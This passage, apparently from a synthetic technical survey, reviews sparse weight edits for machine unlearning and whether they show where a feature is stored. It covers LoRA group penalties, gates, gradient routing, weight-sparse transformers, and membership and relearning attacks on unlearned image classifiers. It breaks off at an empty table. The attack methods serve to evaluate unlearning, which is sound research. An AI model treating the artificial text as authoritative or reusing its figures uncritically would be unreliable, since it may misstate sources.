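A group penalty can also apply to changes to a network's weights. *Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to confine an edit to a few blocks of a transformer, a network built as a stack of similar blocks. The method builds on LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and thin matrices of width 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

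Their method, GS-LoRA, adds such matrices to the feed-forward layers of every block and treats each block's matrices as a group:

$$L_r + \beta\,\max(0,\,c-L_f) + \alpha\sum_l \big(\|B_l\|_F + \|A_l\|_F\big).$$

Here $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the losses on the retain set and the forget set, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the L2 norm of a matrix's entries. If either $A$ or $B$ reaches zero, so does the product $BA$, and the block keeps its original weights. The middle term applies gradient ascent to the loss on the forget set until that loss exceeds the bound $c$, after which the term is zero.

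Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a six-block face-recognition network that could identify 100 people. An extended version, GS-LoRA++, also uses the network's average output for each person before the edit. It pushes the outputs for forgotten people away from their old averages and keeps the outputs for everyone else close to theirs. When they removed ten people, accuracy on those people fell from 72.74% to zero, while accuracy on the rest fell only from 73.81% to 71.35%.

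They varied the penalty strength in a harder test, with only four photographs of each person:

| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Accuracy on forgotten people | Accuracy on the others | Blocks left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.44 | 71.85 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.01 | 3.94 | 70.16 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 69.72 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 6.15 | 67.37 | 5 of 6 |

Up to a strength of 0.1, penalising the change improved forgetting. With so few photographs, an unrestricted edit can learn to fail on those images but still recognise the same people in new ones. Limiting the edit to one block reduced this overfitting. At a strength of 0.5, some recognition returned and accuracy on the other people also fell. The benefit depends on data being scarce. When Zhao and colleagues removed one class from an object detector, the penalty left a trace of the class (a score of 0.40 instead of 0) and made almost no difference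 to the remaining classes, though the edit changed far fewer blocks.

The penalty also limited the loss of accuracy on people the developer had no photographs of. In one test, the retain set lacked five of the people the network was meant to keep recognising. After the network had forgotten 20 others, its accuracy on these five fell from 70.92% to 60.85% with GS-LoRA++, and to 36.91% when nearly all the weights were fine-tuned under an L2 penalty. The protection weakened with repeated requests, and after four rounds of forgetting, accuracy on the five was 23.94% with GS-LoRA++.

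Smaller groups gave sparser edits. With one group per block, half of the groups ended at zero, compared with 87%, or about 21 of 24, when each thin matrix was its own group. Changing a weight matrix requires both of its thin matrices to be nonzero, so the three nonzero ones could alter at most one weight matrix in the whole network. Accuracy on the other people was slightly lower, at 70.09%. The first version of the method, *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2024), attributes the greater sparsity to the flexibility of smaller groups.

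Zhao and colleagues distinguish "real" from "deceptive" forgetting, and they froze the output layer during the edit so that only earlier layers could change. As a check, they then froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer on all 100 people. Accuracy on the forgotten people rose to only about 17%, compared with 70% when they had instead removed people by blanking their weights in the output layer. The edit clearly affected more than the output layer, but 17% is hard to interpret without a network that never saw those people. The "retrained" network in their comparisons isn't a suitable baseline, because they trained it only briefly on a small sample and it correctly identified barely 10% of the people it was meant to recognise.

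### Gates on neurons and connections

A gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a neuron's output or the signal along a connection. At 1 the part works as before, and at 0 it is off. The developer freezes all the weights and trains only the gates, starting with every gate at 1. To keep the edit small, the loss includes the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j (1-s_j),$$

where $s_j$ is the value of gate $j$. This is an L1 penalty on the distance from 1, so a gate stays fully open unless closing it lowers the rest of the loss at a rate above $\lambda$. After training, the developer rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

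*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) applied gates to the language model GPT-2 Small to make its output less toxic. It divided the model into 158 parts: the input, the output, 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 feed-forward layers. These parts have 11,611 connections between them. Each part receives the sum of what earlier parts have added to the residual stream. Cutting a connection removes one earlier part's contribution from the sum that one later part receives, but leaves that contribution in the sums that other parts receive.

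They trained the gates to keep the loss low on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and raise it on toxic comments from the forum 4chan. The penalty grew during training, so that training could first find cuts that worked and then undo the unnecessary ones. (The paper's formula for the penalty is the sum of the gates, which would reward cutting connections, but its explanation requires the form given above.) One run cut 12 connections, and another replaced the signal on 84 connections with its average value.

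| Model | Toxicity of output | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections averaged | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned on the same two goals | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

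Cutting about 0.1% of the connections lowered the average toxicity by more than a quarter and hardly affected performance on ordinary text. Fine-tuning all the weights removed nearly all the toxicity, but the model then performed badly on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage. Li, Davies and Nadeau argue that it helps to adjust only 11,611 gates, because a fine-tuned model has enough free weights to memorise the bad examples instead of losing the general behaviour.

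The paper defines removal as a high loss on toxic text, though, and by that definition the gates did not remove the behaviour. The loss rose only from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 cuts and fell slightly with 84. The edited models' output was less toxic, but they could still predict toxic text about as well as before, which is closer to suppression than to erasure.

Gates can also be used to find the neurons that a feature needs. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) adapts two pruning methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, for this purpose. Both train the gates so that the model still recites a memorised text while a penalty closes as many gates as possible. The neurons whose gates stay open are the candidates for removal. Slimming uses an L1 penalty on the gates, and Hard Concrete uses a smooth approximation to the L0 count.

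To check whether the gates find the right neurons, the researchers stored texts at known locations in the models. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, and trained a separate copy of the model to memorise each one by changing only a small random set of weights. They then tested how many of the neurons containing those weights each method could identify. Hard Concrete did best of five methods, and it also came first in a second test, on texts that the models had memorised during their original training. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the words or word fragments in the target text.

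But the same neurons also helped the model recite other memorised texts, and none of the five methods could remove one text cleanly while preserving the rest. *Forget-It-All* (2026) reports a similar problem when removing several concepts at once from image generators. Switching off every selected neuron removed the concepts but spoiled the images. Sparing a small share of the neurons that were not specific to any concept greatly improved the images without bringing the concepts back.

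## Whether a sparse edit shows where the feature is

A sparse edit that stops a network from using an ability does not by itself show where the ability was stored. Suppose an L1 change penalty confines an edit to 0.1% of a network's weights, and the network stops recognising ships. The small edit would be evidence of erasure if those weights stored the ability, but it may only have interrupted something stored elsewhere, and the ability may still be in the network.

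### The case for the inference

A penalty on weight changes keeps a weight fixed unless changing it lowers the rest of the loss. The edited weights must therefore affect the feature, and if other abilities survive, the edit cannot have disturbed much else. Chang and colleagues trained gates that helped locate sentences they had planted in a few weights, but ordinary training does not confine a sentence to a few weights.

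Many studies check a claim about where a feature is by editing the suspected place and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this check is incomplete, because an edit somewhere else might have worked just as well.

### The same function with different weights

The L1 penalty depends on which weights a network uses to compute its function. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. So if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, the network still computes the same function. The table shows this for a neuron with one incoming weight of 4, one outgoing weight of 1 and no bias.

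| $c$ | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Contribution for an input of 1 | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 40.1 |

If the absolute incoming weights sum to $a$ and the absolute outgoing weights sum to $b$, the L1 norm after rescaling is $ca + b/c$. Its minimum is $2\sqrt{ab}$, reached when the rescaled incoming and outgoing sums are equal. A hard threshold of 0.5 would delete the outgoing weight in the last row but not in the other two, although the neuron computes the same function in all three.

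Rescaling can also move a sparse edit from one neuron to another. Suppose neuron A has an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1, neuron B has 2 and 2, and each adds 4 to the ship score. To stop the network recognising ships, an edit must lower the score by 4. The smallest such edit by L1 norm sets A's outgoing weight to zero, a change of 1, whereas doing the same to B would take a change of 2. Rescaling A's weights to 2 and 2 and B's to 4 and 1 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the smallest edit now sets B's outgoing weight to zero.

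A group penalty has the same weakness. The neuron's weight vector has length 4.12 in the first row of the table and 2.83 in the second.

Rescaling does not change which weights are zero, but a rotation can. Some neighbouring matrices in a transformer have no ReLU or similar function between them, so one can rotate the first and undo the rotation in the second. After a rotation by 45 degrees, a change of 1 to a single weight can become a change of about 0.71 to each of two weights. The L2 norm of the change stays 1, but the L1 norm rises from 1 to about 1.41.

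*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a rotation on the language model Qwen3-4B. Without it, separate training runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights. Rotating one layer before training reduced the overlap in that layer to chance, but the overlap stayed high in the unrotated layers. The positions of the changed weights therefore depended on the coordinates as well as on what the model was learning.

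Individual neurons are less arbitrary locations than individual weights, because most rotations of a layer of ReLU neurons would change its function. A developer could test a sparse edit by rescaling the original network, repeating the edit and checking whether it changes the same neurons.

### Blocking a feature without holding it

Even in fixed coordinates, a feature may be spread across many weights that it shares with other features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by encoding each feature as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron contributes to many features.

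Suppose 100 neurons together represent the outline of a ship, and all of them feed one later neuron that raises the ship score. Setting the later neuron's outgoing weight to zero changes only one weight. Removing the pattern itself means changing at least 100 weights, and damages other features that use the same neurons. An L1 penalty on weight changes therefore favours the single-weight edit, which leaves the pattern in place for any other part of the network that can use it.

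Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a language model stores a fact helps to choose where to edit it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it knew. They located each fact using causal tracing. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92% when asked which city the Space Needle is in. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researchers then copy the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one. A larger recovery in the probability means that those layers carry more information about the fact.

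They then edited each fact separately at nine layers with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The tracing results barely helped to predict which edits would succeed, though they should have helped if editing a fact works best where the model stores it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13).

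ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, the goal closest to unlearning. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

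The study suggests that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was in the edited layer. The evidence covers short factual statements in English and models of up to 6 billion weights. ROME also changes a whole matrix, so the study is about where an edit is made, not how few weights it changes.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, directly test whether a successful edit shows where a feature is. They tried to make the language model Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. They used linear probes to pick the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting the activations of these heads in a fixed direction worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which looked like strong evidence that the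 chosen heads were where the model represented truth.

The difference disappeared when they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Random sets were then often as good as the chosen one, and both did about as well as fine-tuning with no restriction on the heads. When they edited only one head, 5 of the 24 heads they drew at random matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of those 5 had scored highly in the probes.

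This experiment strengthened a behaviour, and removing one may be different. Still, it shows that a sparse unlearning edit should be compared with the best edit of the same size at random places. Fan and colleagues used a simpler control, a random mask. It did worse than SalUn's mask, but SalUn chooses weights by their influence on the loss, and a weight can strongly influence a feature that the network stores elsewhere. In the experiments on Llama, random pruning did nearly as well as targeted pruning after recovery training.

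### Sparse changes without a penalty

Fine-tuning may change few weights for reasons unrelated to where a feature is. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour answers that score well. The training changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, even though nothing in it encouraged sparsity. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changed at least 85%.

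The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs with all the other weights frozen, they got almost the same final weights and equal or better average test scores.

They attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on answers to which it already assigns high probability, so training has little to change. In their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged. A preference-training method that normally gives sparse changes left only about 7% unchanged when the data were unfamiliar to the model. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs raised the share of unchanged weights only from 68.8% to 69.8%.

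Later studies trace much of the effect to rounding. Developers usually run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next value it can store above 0.5 is about 0.504, so a smaller increase to a weight of 0.5 may be rounded away. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning in the more precise float32 format. The model performed identically, but the changes to its weights were no longer sparse.

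Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculated in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a bfloat16 weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its value. Reinforcement learning typically uses a step size of around 0.000003, and the usual optimiser moves a weight by about that much per step, so one step can change the bfloat16 value only of weights smaller than about 0.0008. They found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. More weights change over a whole run, because training software normally keeps a float32 copy of the weights in which the small steps add up.

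Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same training run of a 30-billion-weight model in four formats:

| Number format | Share of weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

Zhu and colleagues also criticise Mukherjee and colleagues for counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, because bfloat16 can record smaller changes in very small weights. Using a test that adjusts to the size of each weight, Zhu and colleagues found that between 36% and 92% of the weights stayed the same in a newer set of models. Raising the step size removed most of the sparsity.

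They don't think rounding explains everything, because the visible changes keep falling in the same regions. In one block of a 1.5-billion-weight model, the overlap between runs on different data was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. They call the sparsity a "surface artifact" of a deeper preference for certain regions, which comes from the original model. However, rounding alone would produce some overlap, because small weights change visibly more easily and all the runs began with the same small weights. Their rotation experiment doesn't settle whether rounding is the cause, because a rotation also changes which weights are small.

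The same effect could make an unlearning edit look localised. If a developer fine-tunes a language model in bfloat16 with a small step size, most weights may keep their stored values even without an L1 penalty. The share of changed weights means little unless the developer also reports the number format and the result of running the same edit without the penalty.

### Choosing the location during training

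A developer can avoid searching for a feature by deciding in advance where the network will learn it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by controlling which examples update which parts of the network. The developer reserves a region for the unwanted feature. All examples pass through the whole network as usual, but a mask blocks the forget set's gradients outside the reserved region. After training, the developer deletes the region.

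Their first test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 and digits 5 to 9 to the rest. They put an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers to encourage each half to specialise. A separate network that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is hard to achieve, because an autoencoder trained on only one set of digits can normally reconstruct the other set quite well.

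For language models, they add spare neurons, route the unwanted text to them during training, delete those neurons, and briefly fine-tune the model on the retain set. They tested this on a 28-million-weight model and a collection of children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more than training a new model without the labelled ones, even after they retrained both models on 64 forest stories.

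Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The reserved neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories and then help predict the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network learns less about forests. When every forest story had a label, a model trained without those stories resisted retraining best. After correction for its general loss of performance, routing did no better than a conventional unlearning method, and retraining had mostly undone that method's effect. The model did worse on the retain set as they routed more data.

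They also trained a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table gives the increase in loss over the original model.

| Stage | Text on dangerous biology | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the neurons | 1.687 | 1.939 |
| After repair and retraining on two biology examples | 0.182 | 0.032 |

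At first, the deletion damaged ordinary text more than the text it was meant to affect. A selective effect appeared only after 32 steps of repair on ordinary text, and it survived up to 20 steps of retraining on the two biology examples. The effect also extended beyond the routed words, since the increase on the biology text was still 0.171 without them. But the lasting increase is modest, and the comparison does not include a model that had never seen the biology text.

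The larger drawback is that the developer must know what to remove before training starts. Cloud and colleagues also found the results sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask. A later paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), masks weight gradients instead of activation gradients, because the earlier approach lets some forget-set information reach other weights. It also switches the reserved weights off for retain examples, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

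*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea after the original training, to models whose weights are divided into many groups called "experts", only a few of which are active at a time. Further training writes hazardous knowledge only into chosen experts, while the others train on general text without the chosen ones. The other experts already contain some hazardous knowledge, and the method relies on it decaying from lack of use, so the question of whether the knowledge is erased or only suppressed applies here too.

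Another approach is to make the whole network sparse, so that each skill uses fewer parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer. This limits the L0 norm directly, without an L1 penalty. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

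They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with a similar overall loss. One circuit, which closes a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, had nine connections.

Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they fixed every part outside a circuit at its average activation, and that its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit's parts. The second result alone would not show whether those parts held the skill or whether removing them merely blocked it. Together, the results are much stronger evidence of where the skill is than a successful edit.

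Even so, the parts are not completely separate. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Some parts also respond to unrelated text. Deleting a circuit could therefore harm other skills. The deletion test measures only immediate damage, so it doesn't show whether the model could quickly relearn the task.

Making a model sparser at a fixed total size simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as an open problem. Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results for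 existing models, using a sparse model trained alongside the original and learned maps that translate between the two models' activations.

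## Membership and relearning tests on image classifiers

Researchers can tell little about whether a feature is gone from where the network was edited, so they also test the edited network's behaviour. The L1 weight penalty has had mixed results in stronger membership tests and relearning tests on image classifiers. In one study, it made a removed class much harder to detect but gave no benefit for individual images.

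### Why one rule for every image misses so much

A simple membership attack applies one learned rule, such as a confidence threshold, to every image. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that such attacks overstate forgetting because some images are much easier to classify than others.

Suppose a network that never saw a clear photograph of a ship gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, and a network that trained on the photograph and then unlearned it gives 0.98. For a blurred photograph, the two values are 0.40 and 0.60. An attacker who uses the same threshold for both photographs can get at most three of these four cases right, but can get all four right with a threshold of 0.97 for the clear photograph and 0.5 for the blurred one.

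Their attack, U-LiRA, builds a separate test for each image. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the model under attack. Some train on the image and then unlearn it, and others never see it. The attacker records the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives the correct class, converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ to spread out values near 0 and 1, and fits a bell curve to each group. If the model under attack gives the converted value $o$, the estimated probability that the image was in its training data is

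$$P = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance, $u$ marks the models that unlearned the image, and $n$ marks those that never saw it. For the blurred photograph, the means are 0.41 and −0.41. If both standard deviations are 0.4 and the model under attack gives a probability of 0.55, then $o$ is 0.20 and $P$ is 0.73, so the attacker guesses that the image was in the training data.

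Hayes and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each copy unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class. Before unlearning, the simple attack was right more than 78% of the time. After l1-sparse unlearning, with a decaying penalty of 0.0005, it was right less than 55% of the time. It was also right less than 55% of the time after SCRUB, a method that trains the network to move away from its old predictions on the forget set and keep them on the retain set. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the simple attack's. For example, if the simple attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would have scored 58% to 62%.

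The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. This supports Dine and colleagues' view that attacks that need little compute are good enough for comparing methods, but a low score on such an attack is poor evidence that unlearning has worked.

Averages also hide differences between images. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning, although l1-sparse unlearning and SCRUB made the largest share of forgotten images harder to identify. L1-sparse unlearning also made a significant fraction of the retained images easier to identify, perhaps because the network overfits them during further training.

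U-LiRA can also miss traces. For one CIFAR-10 image whose values did not follow a bell curve, it scored 50.1%, while a version that fits more flexible curves scored 55.6%.

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 unlearning methods after trying 300 combinations of settings for each, and used U-LiRA on those that withstood an attack that needs less compute. They found plain fine-tuning to be a reliable baseline when well tuned. They did not include l1-sparse unlearning, but their result suggests that a penalty can look more useful than it is if the fine-tuning it is compared with has poor settings.

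Forget accuracy can be misleading even when it is close to the retrained model's. *Learning with Unlearning* reports a test on individual CIFAR-100 images in which SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights on random labels, left forget accuracy at 74.9%, compared with 69.5% after retraining. U-LiRA still separated the two models with a score of 89 out of 100, where 50 is chance. The paper's own method scored 55 with a forget accuracy of 95.6%. The score of 55 is hard to believe, because at least a quarter of the forgotten images must be classified correctly by the edited model and incorrectly by the retrained one, and an attack on individual images should detect that difference. The attack may have been too weak, since it used only eight shadow models on each side.

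### Little leakage, but far from a retrained model

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RULI, a framework that uses separate attacks to answer two questions that U-LiRA combines. The first attack tests whether someone who sees only the unlearned model can tell forgotten images from images the model never trained on. The second tests whether the unlearned model treats a forgotten image as a retrained model would.

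Unlearning also changes a network's outputs on images it never saw, so the choice of comparison models matters. U-LiRA takes its "never seen" values from models that have not undergone unlearning. For the privacy question, RULI takes them from models that have unlearned other images, so that any general effect of the procedure appears on both sides of the comparison.

RULI also chooses harder images. With 256 shadow models, Naderloui and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network had strongly memorised only 627 of 25,000 training images, or 2.5%. A random forget set therefore consists mostly of images that were never at much risk. They built a forget set from 600 strongly memorised images and 600 ordinary ones, then attacked only the memorised ones. (Their text describes l1-sparse unlearning as pruning followed by fine-tuning, but the settings they list are the penalty strengths and schedules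 of the L1 method.)

The table gives attack accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, with 50% as chance.

| Method | Forgotten or never seen? | Unlearned or retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse unlearning | 54.4 | 81.1 |
| SCRUB | 65.5 | 67.4 |

L1-sparse unlearning leaked less about which images had been unlearned, but its outputs were much easier to tell from a retrained model's. Both results make sense if the procedure changes the network's outputs on all images in much the same way. An attacker who sees only the edited network then has nothing to compare its outputs with, but one who also has a retrained model can easily detect the change.

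The accuracies in a related test support this explanation. The l1-sparse network classified 57.5% of the forget set correctly, close to the retrained model's 59.5%. But on strongly memorised images that it was supposed to keep, its accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 96.2% for the retrained model and 70.1% after SCRUB. L1-sparse unlearning reduced accuracy on these images more than any of the other three methods tested.

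Naderloui and colleagues suspect that sparsity caused the loss of accuracy, since about 60% of the weights were zero. But when they reduced this share to 7%, accuracy on the memorised images changed by only one or two points. If sparsity were the main cause, most of the lost accuracy should have returned. The shrinkage of the remaining weights, or the fine-tuning itself, may matter more. They did not test fine-tuning without the penalty, so the effect of the penalty alone is unknown.

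On a larger network, a Swin Transformer with Tiny ImageNet, l1-sparse unlearning again leaked less than SCRUB (57.0% against 63.6% for memorised images). This time it was no easier than SCRUB to distinguish from retraining, with attack accuracies starting at 66% for l1-sparse unlearning and 71% for SCRUB.

The two membership studies also found different amounts of leakage from the method. With their own version of U-LiRA, Naderloui and colleagues scored only 50.2% against l1-sparse unlearning on random images of one class, the kind of forget set on which Hayes and colleagues found clear leakage. Overfitting is a likely reason, since a network that relies more on memorising its training images has more to leak. Hayes and colleagues trained their networks without the usual random alterations to the images and reached only 73% test accuracy, while RULI's shadow models reached at least 88%.

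### How quickly a removed class comes back

Neither study covers the removal of a whole class. RULI excludes it because an attacker could separate a removed class from the others from the images alone. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied pruning masks, solve this problem in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* by leaving five random classes out of the original training. They train on the others and then unlearn one of them. The attacker has to tell that class from the five the network never saw.

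The attack is a relearning test. The attacker takes a few images of a candidate class and fine-tunes the network to recognise them, while holding its outputs on other unfamiliar images near their starting values. It counts the training steps until the network recognises 75% of the candidate images, up to a limit of 75 steps, and repeats this with four step sizes because the count depends heavily on that choice. If $I_j$ is the count for step size $j$, the score is

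$$A = 1-\frac{1}{4\times 75}\sum_{j=1}^{4} I_j.$$

Suppose one class takes 12, 6, 5 and 4 steps to learn, and another takes 60, 30, 24 and 18. The first class scores 0.91 and the second scores 0.56, so the attacker guesses that the network was once trained on the first class.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the unlearned network's weights, which are still close to values at which it recognised the removed class, so a few steps are enough to relearn it. No such nearby solution exists for a class the network never saw. They also found that the attack worked best on networks whose activations for the removed class still differed most from a retrained model's.

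They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on CIFAR20, which merges CIFAR-100's 100 categories into 20 broad ones. The output attack in the table is LiRA, from which U-LiRA derives. All figures are percentages, and chance for the attacks is 50%.

| Method | Accuracy on removed class, CIFAR20 | Output attack, CIFAR20 | Relearning attack, CIFAR20 | Relearning attack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
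| Retrained | 0.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.7 | 59.0 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| L1-sparse unlearning | 0.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 61.6 | 71.0 | 60.2 |
| SCRUB | 1.6 | 50.4 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| SalUn | 3.1 | 59.3 | 95.3 | 81.3 |

The relearning attack reveals clear differences between the methods, although all of them appear to have removed the class when judged by accuracy alone. After plain fine-tuning or SalUn, the network still held enough information about the removed class for the attack to detect it in most cases, so those methods had largely suppressed the class rather than removed it. The L1 penalty reduced attack accuracy by about 24 points on both datasets, and on CIFAR20 no other existing method did better. It reduced general performance only slightly. Test accuracy on CIFAR20 was 51.3% for both l1-sparse unlearning and retraining, and on CIFAR-100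 it was 62.1% for l1-sparse unlearning and 62.6% for retraining.

The sample of removed classes may be small. The described setup has 50 trials, each with one removed class, but most of the detection rates are multiples of 6.25%, or one in sixteen. If the rates come from only 16 removed classes, each attack accuracy is uncertain by roughly five to seven points. The gap between plain fine-tuning and l1-sparse unlearning would still be about three times its standard error. The gap of about 13 points between l1-sparse unlearning and retraining would be much less certain, although it is more credible because it appears on two datasets and two kinds of network.

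The attack needs access to the network's weights, but an attacker without access can train a copy of the network and attack that instead. Xiao and colleagues did this for the CIFAR20 network, training the copy on its outputs for 20 million queries. For plain fine-tuning, the attack was still right 83% of the time. They did not try this on l1-sparse unlearning.

### The penalty as part of a larger method

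Xiao and colleagues also propose a two-phase unlearning method. The first phase trains the network on the forget set alone, with a loss that pushes its activations to be orthogonal to their original values. The second trains it on the retain set with an L1 weight penalty. Against this method, the relearning attack scored 52.3% on CIFAR-20 and 50.7% on CIFAR-100, close to chance.

To see what each part contributed, they removed one at a time. They report that the L1 penalty reduced attack accuracy on classes by 35.07%, without stating whether this means percentage points or a proportion, or which dataset it refers to. The two readings imply the following attack accuracies without the penalty:

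| Dataset | With the penalty | Without it, if 35.07 is in points | Without it, if 35.07% is a proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR20 | 52.3 | 87.4 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.7 | 85.8 | 78.1 |

Percentage points seem more likely, since the same paragraph gives other changes in accuracy as plain differences. In that case, the method without its penalty is about as easy to attack as plain fine-tuning. Even on the other reading, the penalty accounts for most of the protection.

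Replacing the first phase with random labelling and keeping the second gave an attack accuracy at most about six points higher than the full method's. Random labelling alone had an attack accuracy of 95.5% on CIFAR20. These results also suggest that training on the retain set with the penalty matters more than how the first phase disrupts the class.

The size of the effect is still puzzling, because the penalty strength was only 0.00001, one fiftieth of the value Jia and colleagues used. For ResNet-18, the step size in the second phase was at most 0.005. With ordinary gradient steps, the penalty by itself would move a weight by only about 0.00015 over roughly 3,000 steps (assuming batches of 128), or perhaps 0.0015 with momentum.

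The choice of optimiser could explain the effect in the transformer. Xiao and colleagues apparently trained that network with Adam, a relative of RMSProp. If the second phase also used Adam, even a very weak penalty could quickly move a weight that hardly affects the retain loss. This is a conjecture, and it would not explain a large effect in ResNet-18 if that network was updated with ordinary gradient steps.

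They left the penalty out when they used the method to remove particular people's faces from Stable Diffusion, because they feared it would harm such a large model. The model was still slow to relearn a removed face, taking about 75 steps, compared with 65 for a retrained model and 20 after SalUn. The penalty is therefore not always necessary, at least when another part of the method alters the activations directly.

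### No gain for individual images

The attack on individual images works differently, because the speed at which a network relearns a single image reveals little. The attacker first runs LiRA and picks the 20,000 images it rates most likely to be training data. The attacker then fine-tunes the network on these images for five epochs with a small step size and runs LiRA again. If the network still holds traces of the forgotten images, its confidence on them should rise more than its confidence on images it was never trained on.

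The table shows the results for a random 10% of CIFAR20. The advantage is the network's accuracy on forgotten images minus its accuracy on the test set, in percentage points.

| Method | Advantage on forgotten images | Attack before relearning | Attack after relearning |
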